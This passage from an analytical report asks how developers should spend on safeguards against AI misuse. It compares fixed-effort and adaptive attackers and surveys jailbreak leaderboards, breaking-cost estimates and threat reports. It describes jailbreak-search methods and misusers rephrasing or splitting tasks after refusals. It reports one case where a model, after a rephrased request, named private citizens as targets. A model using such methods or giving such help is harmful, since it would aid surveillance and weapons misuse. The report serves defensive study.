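The first term is the loss at the worst exposed target, and the second is an average over the targets that a fixed-effort attacker might choose.

Shan and Zhuang prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. They also consider a government that must plan as if the attacker were certainly adaptive or certainly fixed-effort. They prove that planning for an adaptive attacker is at least as good as the alternative when the probability of a fixed-effort attacker is no higher than a threshold $T$. The theorem allows $T$ to be anything from zero up, so whether planning for an adaptive attacker is usually better depends on the values used in the model.

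For those, they used estimates of expected property losses from terrorism in 47 US urban areas. The estimates range from \$413 million for New York to \$0.2 million for Fresno, with Chicago at \$115 million and San Francisco at \$57 million. The budget was \$675 million, the total federal grants to these areas in 2004.

In one of their cases, each extra million dollars cuts an attack's chance of success by about 1%, and a fixed-effort attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. A government that plans only for this attacker spends about \$400 million on New York and the rest on Chicago. San Francisco gets nothing, so an adaptive attacker would attack there. The game-based plan protects five cities heavily, gives a token amount to a sixth, and lowers the expected loss to the same level in all six. The next table shows these results, with expected losses in millions of dollars.

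| Plan | Adaptive attacker | Fixed-effort attacker | Each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fixed-effort attacker | 57.0 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| Assumes an adaptive attacker | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assumes each is equally likely | 24.5 | 16.4 | 20.5 |

The plan for a fixed-effort attacker has an expected loss of $57q+7.5(1-q)$, which equals the game-based plan's 20.9 when $q$ is about 0.27. The game-based plan is therefore better unless the attacker is more than 73% likely to be the fixed-effort kind. If the two kinds are equally likely, a government using the game-based plan would gain little from learning those odds, because the best plan for them reduces the expected loss only to 20.5. But learning which kind of attacker it faced would reduce the expected loss by about a third, to 14.2, because the government could choose the right plan each time.

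This was the lowest threshold among Shan and Zhuang's twelve main cases, and the others ranged from 0.81 to 1. The cases combined three levels of cost-effectiveness with four kinds of fixed-effort attacker, who strike only the top city or choose among the top two, the top five or all 47. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget between zero and \$2 billion, the threshold stayed above 0.58. It was always 1 when the fixed-effort attacker was equally likely to strike any of the 47 cities, because the two plans are then identical, for the same reason as in Azim and Abdallah's exponential case.

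The results support critics who argued that the actual grants did too little to protect the most valuable targets. New York had 52% of the expected property loss but got \$47 million, or 7% of the money, while Fresno got \$7 million. If each million cut an attack's chance of success by 1%, the grants would have left an expected loss of about \$258 million from an attack on New York, twelve times the loss under the game-based plan. The 1% is an assumption, and the grants were also meant to prevent harms other than property damage.

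### When the game-based plan is the wrong choice

Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that the threshold can fall below one-half in extreme cases. In the fraud and hacking example, this would happen if fixed-effort attackers only asked for help with hacking, perhaps because the jailbreak they all copied works only there. The chance-based plan would reduce their damage to zero, while the game-based plan would leave it at 66.7. The game-based plan would then be better only if the probability of an adaptive attacker were above two-thirds.

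The usual advantage of game-based plans therefore depends on what the defender knows about fixed-effort attackers. In Shan and Zhuang's main cases, these attackers either strike the most valuable cities, which the game-based plan protects anyway, or strike everywhere equally. If a developer has reliable evidence that most copied jailbreaks are in one domain, it should give that evidence some weight. Reliability matters because the chance-based plan uses the $h_i$, which the game-based plan doesn't. The model assumes that the government knows every $h_i$ exactly, and a mistake in them would make the chance-based plan worse than it looks.

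For AI misuse, a more important assumption in Shan and Zhuang's model is that the total probability of an attack is fixed and is the same for both kinds of attacker. No amount of protection therefore makes an attacker give up, which is why they find that the government's expected loss never rises as the attacker becomes more likely to be the fixed-effort kind. In the single-target example, by contrast, the developer was better off facing the adaptive attacker when the stakes were high, because it could deter that attacker completely.

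Deterrence also changes which mistake is worse. In the single-target example with a loss of $L=200$, the best amount to spend was 3.41 against a fixed-effort attacker and 9 against an adaptive one. The total costs, including expected damage, are as follows.

| Spending | Adaptive attacker | Fixed-effort attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.41 | 10.13 | 9.99 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 12.56 |

Planning for a fixed-effort attacker and meeting an adaptive one costs an extra 1.13, while the opposite mistake costs an extra 2.57. Of these two plans, the one for an adaptive attacker, which spends 9, is better only if the attacker is more than about 70% likely to be adaptive. Shan and Zhuang's lowest main threshold corresponds to a likelihood of only 27%.

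The results differ partly because Shan and Zhuang's two plans cost the same. A government that wrongly expects an adaptive attacker puts some of its money in the wrong cities, but it doesn't spend more. In the single-target case, a developer that plans for an adaptive attacker spends an extra 5.59 whether or not one appears.

The other reason is that with a single target, the adaptive attacker can't switch to a weaker one. At a spending level of 3.41, the adaptive attacker succeeds 3.36% of the time and the fixed-effort attacker 3.29%, so a developer that prepared for the wrong one suffers almost the same damage. It mainly misses a chance to end the attacks. With several targets, the adaptive attacker can choose the one the defender left exposed, as in San Francisco, where the expected loss was more than seven times what the chance-based plan allowed for.

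The 70% figure also depends heavily on the stakes. At $L=200$, full deterrence is barely worthwhile even if the attacker is certainly adaptive. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 33% at $L=300$ and 17% at $L=400$. When the stakes are high enough, planning for an adaptive attacker is therefore the better choice in the single-target model too, even if there probably isn't one.

A developer can set its total spending between the two extremes. At $L=200$ and even odds, the best amount is about 4.8, with an expected total cost of 9.90, compared with 10.06 for spending 3.41 and 10.78 for spending 9. Compromise helps here because returns diminish smoothly. The gain is small, but a developer unsure about its attackers should usually spend more than it would against fixed-effort misusers alone, and less than full deterrence requires unless the stakes are high.

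### Can experts estimate what an attacker will choose?

All of these calculations require an assumption about where attacks will fall. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) describes how an analyst can represent terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices that the attacker makes. The first approach is probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Analysts list the possible sequences of events, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and combine the results. There was a long dispute in the United States over whether this method also works for people who react to defences.

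In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents terrorists might use. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choices of agent and target. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method at DHS's request. Its *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) recommended against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

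The National Research Council's main objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It argued that natural disasters can be modelled purely as random events, but terrorists observe defensive preparations and adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses. In one of the three alternatives it proposed, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The review also criticised the assessment's mathematics and complexity, so its verdict did not rest only on how the assessment modelled attackers.

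Five members of the review committee restated the case in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They imagined experts using the DHS method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center and another to their using planes as weapons, multiplied the two, and judged the risk insignificant.

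This example is less convincing than it looks. If terrorists had ten thousand equally attractive plots to choose from, each one would be improbable, and adding up their risks would give the right total. But if a government decides that one target needs no protection because an attack on it is improbable, that decision makes the target more attractive.

DHS (2008) replied that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their estimates. One member of the review committee had argued at a meeting that this was possible. DHS also objected that the proposed alternatives assumed terrorists would know which attack did the most damage. Even the government's own models could not always predict this, so a realistic analysis would have to use the damage that terrorists expected, which nobody knew. DHS added that a simpler scoring method had confirmed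 75% to 80% of its ranking. But two methods can agree on a ranking even if neither accounts for how attackers would respond to a change in the defences.

DHS attached a letter from two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, who had asked seven experts about the method in general. Five agreed that it was useful for assessing terrorism risk, including Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whose own model used elements of game theory. The other two had reservations about relying on it alone and wanted to supplement it with other approaches, not replace it. One of them was Vicki Bier, co-author of the game model with Zhuang. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because DHS had commissioned it and the experts did not necessarily know how DHS had applied the method. It does suggest that the two camps were closer than they appeared in the official exchange.

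Von Winterfeldt and Ezell accepted that attack probabilities depend on the defences. They proposed estimating the probabilities for the current defences and reassessing them whenever the government adds new ones. The fraud and hacking example shows that this can fail if analysts reassess only after attackers have moved. Suppose the analysts start by assuming that fraud and hacking are equally likely, put all 20 units into hacking, and expect damage of 50. An adaptive attacker moves to fraud and causes damage of 100. The analysts then see that every attack is in fraud and move all the money there, so the attacker moves to hacking and causes damage of 80. This could repeat forever without the analysts finding the split that limits the damage to 66.7.

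To find the best split, the analysts would have to estimate the attack probabilities under every possible split. Doing this well would mean working out the attacker's best reply to each one, as a game model does. Probabilistic risk analysis can therefore deal with adaptive attackers in principle, but analysts cannot rely on a single set of probabilities when their decision would change them.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raised a problem that reassessment doesn't solve. Terrorists can research different attacks before choosing one, so they may know things that the analysts don't. Ezell responded that the article only repackaged limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not addressed their technical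 points. They argued that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

Suppose one of an AI developer's two safeguards has a serious flaw, and the developer can't tell which. Its analysts would estimate a 50% chance that an attacker chooses the flawed one. But an attacker who has tried both will choose it every time, so the true risk is twice the estimate. The analysts reasoned correctly from what they knew, and thinking more carefully about the attacker's motives would not have helped.

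DHS's objection about consequences may also apply to AI misuse, but only to part of the attacker's decision. Someone who has tried a model's safeguards knows a lot about which requests it refuses, but may have little idea which kind of help would lead to the most harm. A developer can therefore reasonably assume that attackers find weak safeguards without also assuming that they choose the most damaging way to exploit them.

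Some methods fall between the two camps. Adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, drops the assumption that each side knows what the other knows and wants. Paté-Cornell and Guikema took a simpler route. They made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value to the attacker, as the defender estimates it. If option $i$ has expected value $U_i$, the attacker chooses it with probability

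$$\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

The attacker is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one. Paté-Cornell and Guikema explain that this partly reflects the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker wants. If the defender knew this for certain, they could assign a probability of one to the attacker's best option, as a standard game model does.

In the fraud and hacking example, suppose the attacker values an attack by the damage it does. The best plan under this rule spends about 13.2 on fraud and 6.8 on hacking, with expected damage of 64.9. The chance-based plan would spend nothing on fraud, but this plan spends two-thirds of the budget there, even though the attacker only tends to choose the more damaging domain.

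## Do safeguard tests measure random failure or resistance to an adaptive attacker?

The allocation models take the attacker's chance of success as given, but a developer has to estimate it by testing its safeguards. Some testers replay ordinary conversations and count the failures. Others spend hours looking for a jailbreak and change their approach each time the AI model refuses. A developer should know whether a test measures random failure or resistance to an adaptive attacker before using the result to plan its spending.

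The table orders the main tests by how much the tester learns from the model under attack.

| Test | What the tester learns from the replies | Threat it best represents |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying ordinary conversations | Nothing | Random faults |
| Sending a fixed set of prompts | Nothing | A fixed-effort attacker who copies known jailbreaks |
| Trying random combinations of known techniques | Which combinations to keep | A persistent attacker with no expertise |
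| Trying combinations that an expert chose in advance | Which combinations to keep | A skilled attacker who doesn't tailor the attack to the model |
| Searching with each reply as a guide | What to try next | An adaptive attacker |

Someone who tries everything on a list and keeps whatever works is closer to a fixed-effort attacker than to an adaptive one, because the list stays the same when the defences change.

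### Forecasting rare failures

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and replaces the older model's last answer with one from the new model. The forecast is the share of these new answers that are bad. The median error was 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

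OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these prompts with replays of ordinary conversations, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. Difficult prompts may show how a model handles hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a failure.

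For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations were more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and the worst forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI also doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Replay is further limited as a test of misuse because the users wrote their messages to the old model. Even if some of them were adaptive misusers, replay keeps their words fixed and so treats them as fixed-effort attackers.

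Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test at all. They estimate each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. They then look at how the highest chance grows with the number of queries. If a query has a chance $p$, they give it the score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend the line to the number expected after release.

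For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $10^{-6}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and a straight-line forecast shrinks it by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query would then have a $10^{-4.5}$ chance among 10,000 queries and about a $10^{-3.4}$ chance, or one in 2,400, among 100,000. A developer that tried each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

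When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But a model wrote all 100,000 queries about each dangerous substance from a single instruction, without seeing which ones had failed. The forecasts therefore estimate the risk from many people asking similar questions, not from an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

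Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would produce an average of only 0.05 harmful answers in that many. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for how much more often that version gives harmful answers.

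Automated red-teaming also finds rare failures quickly, by moving towards prompts that make the model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this shows where a model fails but not how probable the failure is. To estimate that probability, they search in stages, keep only the prompts with the worst results at each stage, and record what fraction they kept. If three stages each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts in the last group reach the severity of interest, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2$, or 0.02%. So far they have tested this on answers that are far too long or repetitive, not on help with dangerous tasks. They warn that the probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts and not to real use.

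Jones and colleagues raise the related objection that a search for failures can turn up some that are too rare ever to occur in practice. This is a good objection if the developer is worried about random faults, but it is much weaker for misuse, because an adaptive attacker runs the same kind of search.

### What a fixed set of prompts can show

Many published safety scores come from standard sets of attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Its index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

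Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers recent models and gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private so that they stay out of training data. Otherwise, a model could learn to refuse those particular prompts and score better without becoming harder to misuse.

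These scores are averages, which can hide a few prompts that always work. The average is the right measure for a fixed-effort attacker who picks a known jailbreak at random, but the best prompt matters more if the attacker can tell which prompts work.

### Random and expert-chosen combinations

The most detailed comparison of unskilled and skilled attacks comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, began with 67 known techniques, such as role-play and false claims of authority, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 that seemed likely to work.

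They tried all 1,500 variants on four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical requests for dangerous information, and the other half were less technical but made the harmful intent obvious. Sending every request with every variant to every model would have taken more than two million attempts, so they filtered the variants in three stages:

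1. They tried each variant on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining variants on all 72 requests and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

The first stage uses few resources and rejects few good candidates. By the binomial formula, a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it, and one that works on 10% has a 0.5% chance.

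The next table shows how many variants were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attacker drawing combinations at random would need to try about 16 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's list, one or two attempts would usually be enough for Grok and about two for Gemini. The list reduces the number of attempts more for Gemini, so ranking models by random attacks can understate how exposed a model is to experienced attackers.

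The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared the automated system that judged the answers with human judgements and found that it missed 24% of the successful attacks but wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a variant that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar.

The zeros are good evidence that working jailbreaks are rare among these combinations, but not that there are none. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked on a model, there would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, yet a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make the result stronger, since the same list did so well against the other two models.

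OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, including the two in Gray Swan's November results. Gray Swan's percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a single successful attempt is much easier than a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's count of expert-chosen universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero for biology but was similar or higher in the other four domains, which is why each new version needs to be tested again.

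### Can random attacks find the weak points?

Timm and colleagues also compared average attack success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains, which gives ten pairs of model and domain. They ranked the pairs by the success of the random attacks, then by the success of the expert-chosen ones. The correlation between the rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

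Random combinations are useful for a developer with a small testing budget. They are cheap to generate, need no expert, and seem to show which domains would be weakest against a skilled attacker. The developer can then send its experts to those domains or harden them first.

But the correlation is between rankings, and a developer also needs the actual success rates to divide its budget well. Suppose random attacks succeed 2% of the time in one domain and 4% in another. Expert attacks could succeed 20% and 22% of the time, or 20% and 90%, and the rankings would agree in both cases. In the first case the developer should treat the domains almost equally, and in the second it should probably put most of its effort into the domain with the 90% rate.

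The evidence for the correlation is also narrow. It comes from ten pairs on the two weaker models, and one red-teamer chose all the expert attacks. Both lists used the same 67 techniques, so neither could reveal a weakness to any other technique. The expert also didn't tailor the list to any particular model. The result suggests that skill in combining known techniques doesn't change where the weak points are, but someone who studies one model closely could still find others.

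### What does it cost to break a model?

FAR.AI converts its results into a breaking cost, which it defines as the expected amount an attacker spends before finding one universal jailbreak. Roughly, the formula is

$$\text{cost}=\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried}\times\text{redundancy}$$

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for one query. The attempts per candidate depend on how the attacker tests each possible jailbreak. FAR.AI imagines someone who first tries a candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. To be confident that a survivor works on at least 75% of requests, the attacker then needs 103 attempts in total, or 95 more. If 5% of candidates survive the first 8 attempts, the average is

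$$8+0.05\times95=12.75$$

The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 200 works, the attacker tries 200 on average.

Redundancy corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. If ten working jailbreaks are minor variations on one trick, the attacker has only one thing to find, so counting them as ten would make the model look easier to break than it is. FAR.AI measures how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks has in common. For two equally good jailbreaks, the correction is 1 if they have none in common, 1.5 if they share half of all the techniques they use between them, and 2 if they are identical.

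With an invented price of \$0.03 per attempt and a redundancy of 2, the cost is

$$0.03\times12.75\times200\times2=153$$

or \$153. Halving the share of candidates that work would double this, as would doubling the price of a query. Hardening mainly affects the cost by making working candidates rarer.

FAR.AI compares this attacker with a blind one who skips the first check and runs the full test on every candidate. The table lists the estimated costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

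| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | \$102 | \$719 | \$307 | \$3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | \$136 | \$838 | \$393 | \$2,800 |
| Explosives | \$164 | \$925 | \$316 | \$1,900 |
| Cyber | \$206 | \$954 | \$581 | \$6,200 |
| Biological | above \$14,200 | above \$14,200 | above \$14,200 | above \$14,200 |

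Where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, screening cuts the effort required to between about a fifth and an eleventh of a blind attacker's. The screening attacker learns from the model only when to give up on a candidate, but this matters more than many differences in defence would. A developer that assumed attackers were blind would overestimate its protection several times over.

The leaderboard's headline figures use a simpler calculation, which divides the total spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across all domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts Grok's cost in the cyber domain at \$24, the lowest of its five. By the longer formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok has universal jailbreaks. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they could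 give a developer opposite answers about which domain to harden first. The longer formula is probably the better estimate of the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, because the simple average falls whenever testers find another variation on the same trick.

### Why "above \$14,200" is not a price

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. A limited test can't justify that conclusion, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with about 3. If a test of this size were expected to find 3 working jailbreaks, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none. They can therefore be 95% confident that the expected number is at most 3, and that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least \$14,200.

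This lower bound depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI tried ten times as many random variants and still found nothing, the bound would rise to about \$142,000 without any change in the safeguards. The bound is also the same for all twelve pairs of model and domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to tell which is the most secure. The real costs could be very different.

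The figures also depend on FAR.AI's method. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing suspended accounts, so a beginner might spend far more. But they are based on random search, and an experienced attacker would need to try far fewer candidates.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running such a search for every variant and request would have cost too much. According to Timm and colleagues, these adaptive searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. An attacker can choose the cheapest method available, so adding a method can only lower the cost of breaking a model or leave it unchanged. This hardly matters for Grok 4.5, which random search already breaks cheaply. For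 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, \$14,200 is a lower bound for one method only, and an adaptive search might succeed for less.

### Tests in which the attacker learns

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They can see how the model responds and change their approach, so this test is much closer to measuring resistance to an adaptive attacker. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes this time rising from minutes to several hours between model generations, or roughly fortyfold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that this figure is for biological misuse and compares two models released six months apart. The experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

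In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak had increased from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At an illustrative wage of \$100 an hour, that time would cost about \$17 for the weaker model and \$700 for the stronger one. The higher cost might deter a casual attacker, but probably not a well-funded group that expects to use the jailbreak many times.

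The improvement doesn't extend to everything a model can do. Davies contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and also describes a range from about 30 minutes to 5 hours between the latest models of different providers. A developer that quoted only its biology result would give a very misleading impression of its other safeguards.

The fortyfold figure comes from comparing two models, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. AISI's experts presumably also gain experience from one test to the next, so the safeguards may have improved more than the times suggest, although a real attacker could gain experience in the same way.

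Public contests involve many more people. Figures from Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions cover 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success, so the participants who never succeeded must have sent few messages, had much less skill, or both. The average success rate per message therefore describes neither group well, and a developer worried about serious misuse should be concerned mainly with the most successful attackers.

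Testers can also measure an attacker's effort in computation. A risk-compute curve plots an attack's chance of success against the total number of arithmetic operations it has used. Unlike a test that allows every attack the same number of attempts, the curve accounts for how much computation those attempts use. Suppose that after 100 attempts, an automated search has succeeded 60% of the time and a simple template 40% of the time, but the search uses a thousand times as much computation. The search looks stronger if the tester counts attempts, but an attacker with little computing power would do better with the template. The curve doesn't include people's time or the risk of losing an account.

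### How much of the model's curve do the tests supply?

The allocation models require a curve that gives an attack's chance of success for every combination of the attacker's effort and the defender's spending. Tests on a fixed set of prompts hold effort constant and measure success. AISI's experts continue until they succeed, and AISI measures their effort. Each approach gives one point on the curve for each AI model tested.

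FAR.AI's random search results show how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of tries. If a share $s$ of candidates works, the chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak in $y$ tries is close to $1-(1-s)^y$, the formula Ebel and Mitra use for an attacker who learns nothing from failure. For Grok 4.5, with $s$ at 6.3%, the chance is about 51% after 11 candidates and 96% after 50. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with $s$ at 1.8%, it is about 18% after 11 and 60% after 50. Ebel and Mitra's attacker keeps trying as long as success is worth more than the average cost of achieving it. By FAR.AI's simple measure, query charges alone would make the search unprofitable only if a universal jailbreak for Grok were worth less than about \$58 to the attacker.

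The formula fits this well because the attacker picks candidates at random. If an attacker learned from the replies, the chance of success would rise with each failure, but there are no comparable results for plotting that rise. AISI's times show that attackers eventually succeeded against every system it tested, but not how steeply their chance of success rose before then.

The sources give almost no data on how much defenders spend. FAR.AI attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, and Davies attributes improvements in safeguards to investment by developers rather than to smarter models. In AISI's data, capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. This makes spending on safeguards a plausible explanation, but neither FAR.AI nor Davies says how much the developers spent. Comparing Claude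 with Grok can't isolate the effect of spending, because the two differ in far more than their safeguard budgets.

A developer could fill part of this gap with its own data. It knows what each safeguard costs, and it could measure resistance by giving red-teamers several versions of one model, with different safeguards switched on, and recording how long they take to break each one. It would need to assign a different team to each version or randomize the order, since people who have broken one version will be quicker with the next. The result would be a rough curve of resistance against cost for one model, and the developer would have to repeat the exercise as attackers learned new methods.

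Even a complete curve would not show how much effort attackers choose to make. Red-teamers keep attacking because it is their job, while a misuser may give up after one refusal or switch to a less protected model. The developer can only learn how common each response is by observing misusers.

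## Do real misusers adapt the way the models assume?

The allocation models assume that an adaptive attacker sees the defences, weighs the likely gain against the effort, picks the best method, and stops when no method is worth the effort. In records of real misuse, organised misusers often change their approach after a refusal, but they see only some of the defences, and many attackers keep a method that works well enough instead of looking for the best one. There is very little evidence about what makes attackers stop.

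### Jailbreak attempts in public conversations

If safeguards force misusers to work harder, their messages might become longer or more elaborate. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most of the conversations came from general chatbot users. Others came from red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON and from a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

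Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations by automated toxicity scores. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model produced toxic text, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of all the conversations.

They then compared successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, using a sample of about 104,000 conversations. The measures included length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and how well a language model could predict the text. For each comparison they calculated a statistic called Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the score of a random user message from one group and $Y$ the score of a random message from another, then

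$$\delta=P(X>Y)-P(X<Y)$$

A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a value of 1 means every message in the first group scores higher than every message in the second. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

The average difference across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three differences were large enough to count, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was in message length, at 0.20, which means a random message from a successful jailbreak is longer than a random one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

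The study also has some evidence on how users respond when safeguards improve. In the one dataset that covers a long enough period, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. The users' messages barely changed in toxicity or complexity. If most of these users had been adaptive, their messages should have shown some sign of extra effort. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at about the complexity of ordinary conversation, and that this casts doubt on the idea of an escalating arms race.

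This fits a large population of fixed-effort users, but it reveals little about skilled attackers, because the method tends to leave out the attempts an adaptive attacker would make. A calm, well-disguised request for dangerous technical help would probably get a low toxicity score and count as normal, while an exchange of insults would count as a successful jailbreak.

The complexity of a message is also a poor measure of the effort behind it. Someone may take a week to find a short prompt that works, and a task split over ten innocent-looking conversations would appear in the data as ten normal ones. People with serious criminal plans also have good reason to keep their conversations out of public datasets. Creo and colleagues accept that more sophisticated jailbreaks may exist, and warn that ordinary users could copy one that researchers developed.

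### What misusers do after a refusal

Developers' threat reports describe persistent misusers in more detail. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At least seven of the cyber, influence, surveillance and weapons development operations it describes ran into refusals or blocked requests. The table sorts these seven by what the people behind them did next.

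| Response | Operations | Who responded this way |
|---|---|---|
| No further attempt on record | 2 | A China-based group recruiting informants in Syria; Iranian surveillance units |
| Rephrased the request | 3 | A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic; a business selling election manipulation in Malaysia; a user linked to a Chinese police academy |
| Split or disguised the task | 2 | An Iranian malware developer; a weapons-engineering group in Yemen |
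| Changed account | None clearly because of a refusal | Three operations used many accounts |
| Changed model | None clearly because of a refusal | Several operations used more than one model |

The first row doesn't show that anyone gave up. Anthropic may have left later attempts out of its summary, and both groups continued to get help with other tasks. The Iranian units, for example, were refused when they openly asked for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

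Rephrasing had mixed results. The propagandist wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources, which was probably less dangerous for those people. The election business accepted milder wording but kept building the same tool. The police academy user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control. A developer that counted only the initial refusals would record three successes, although the refusal may have reduced the harm in only one case.

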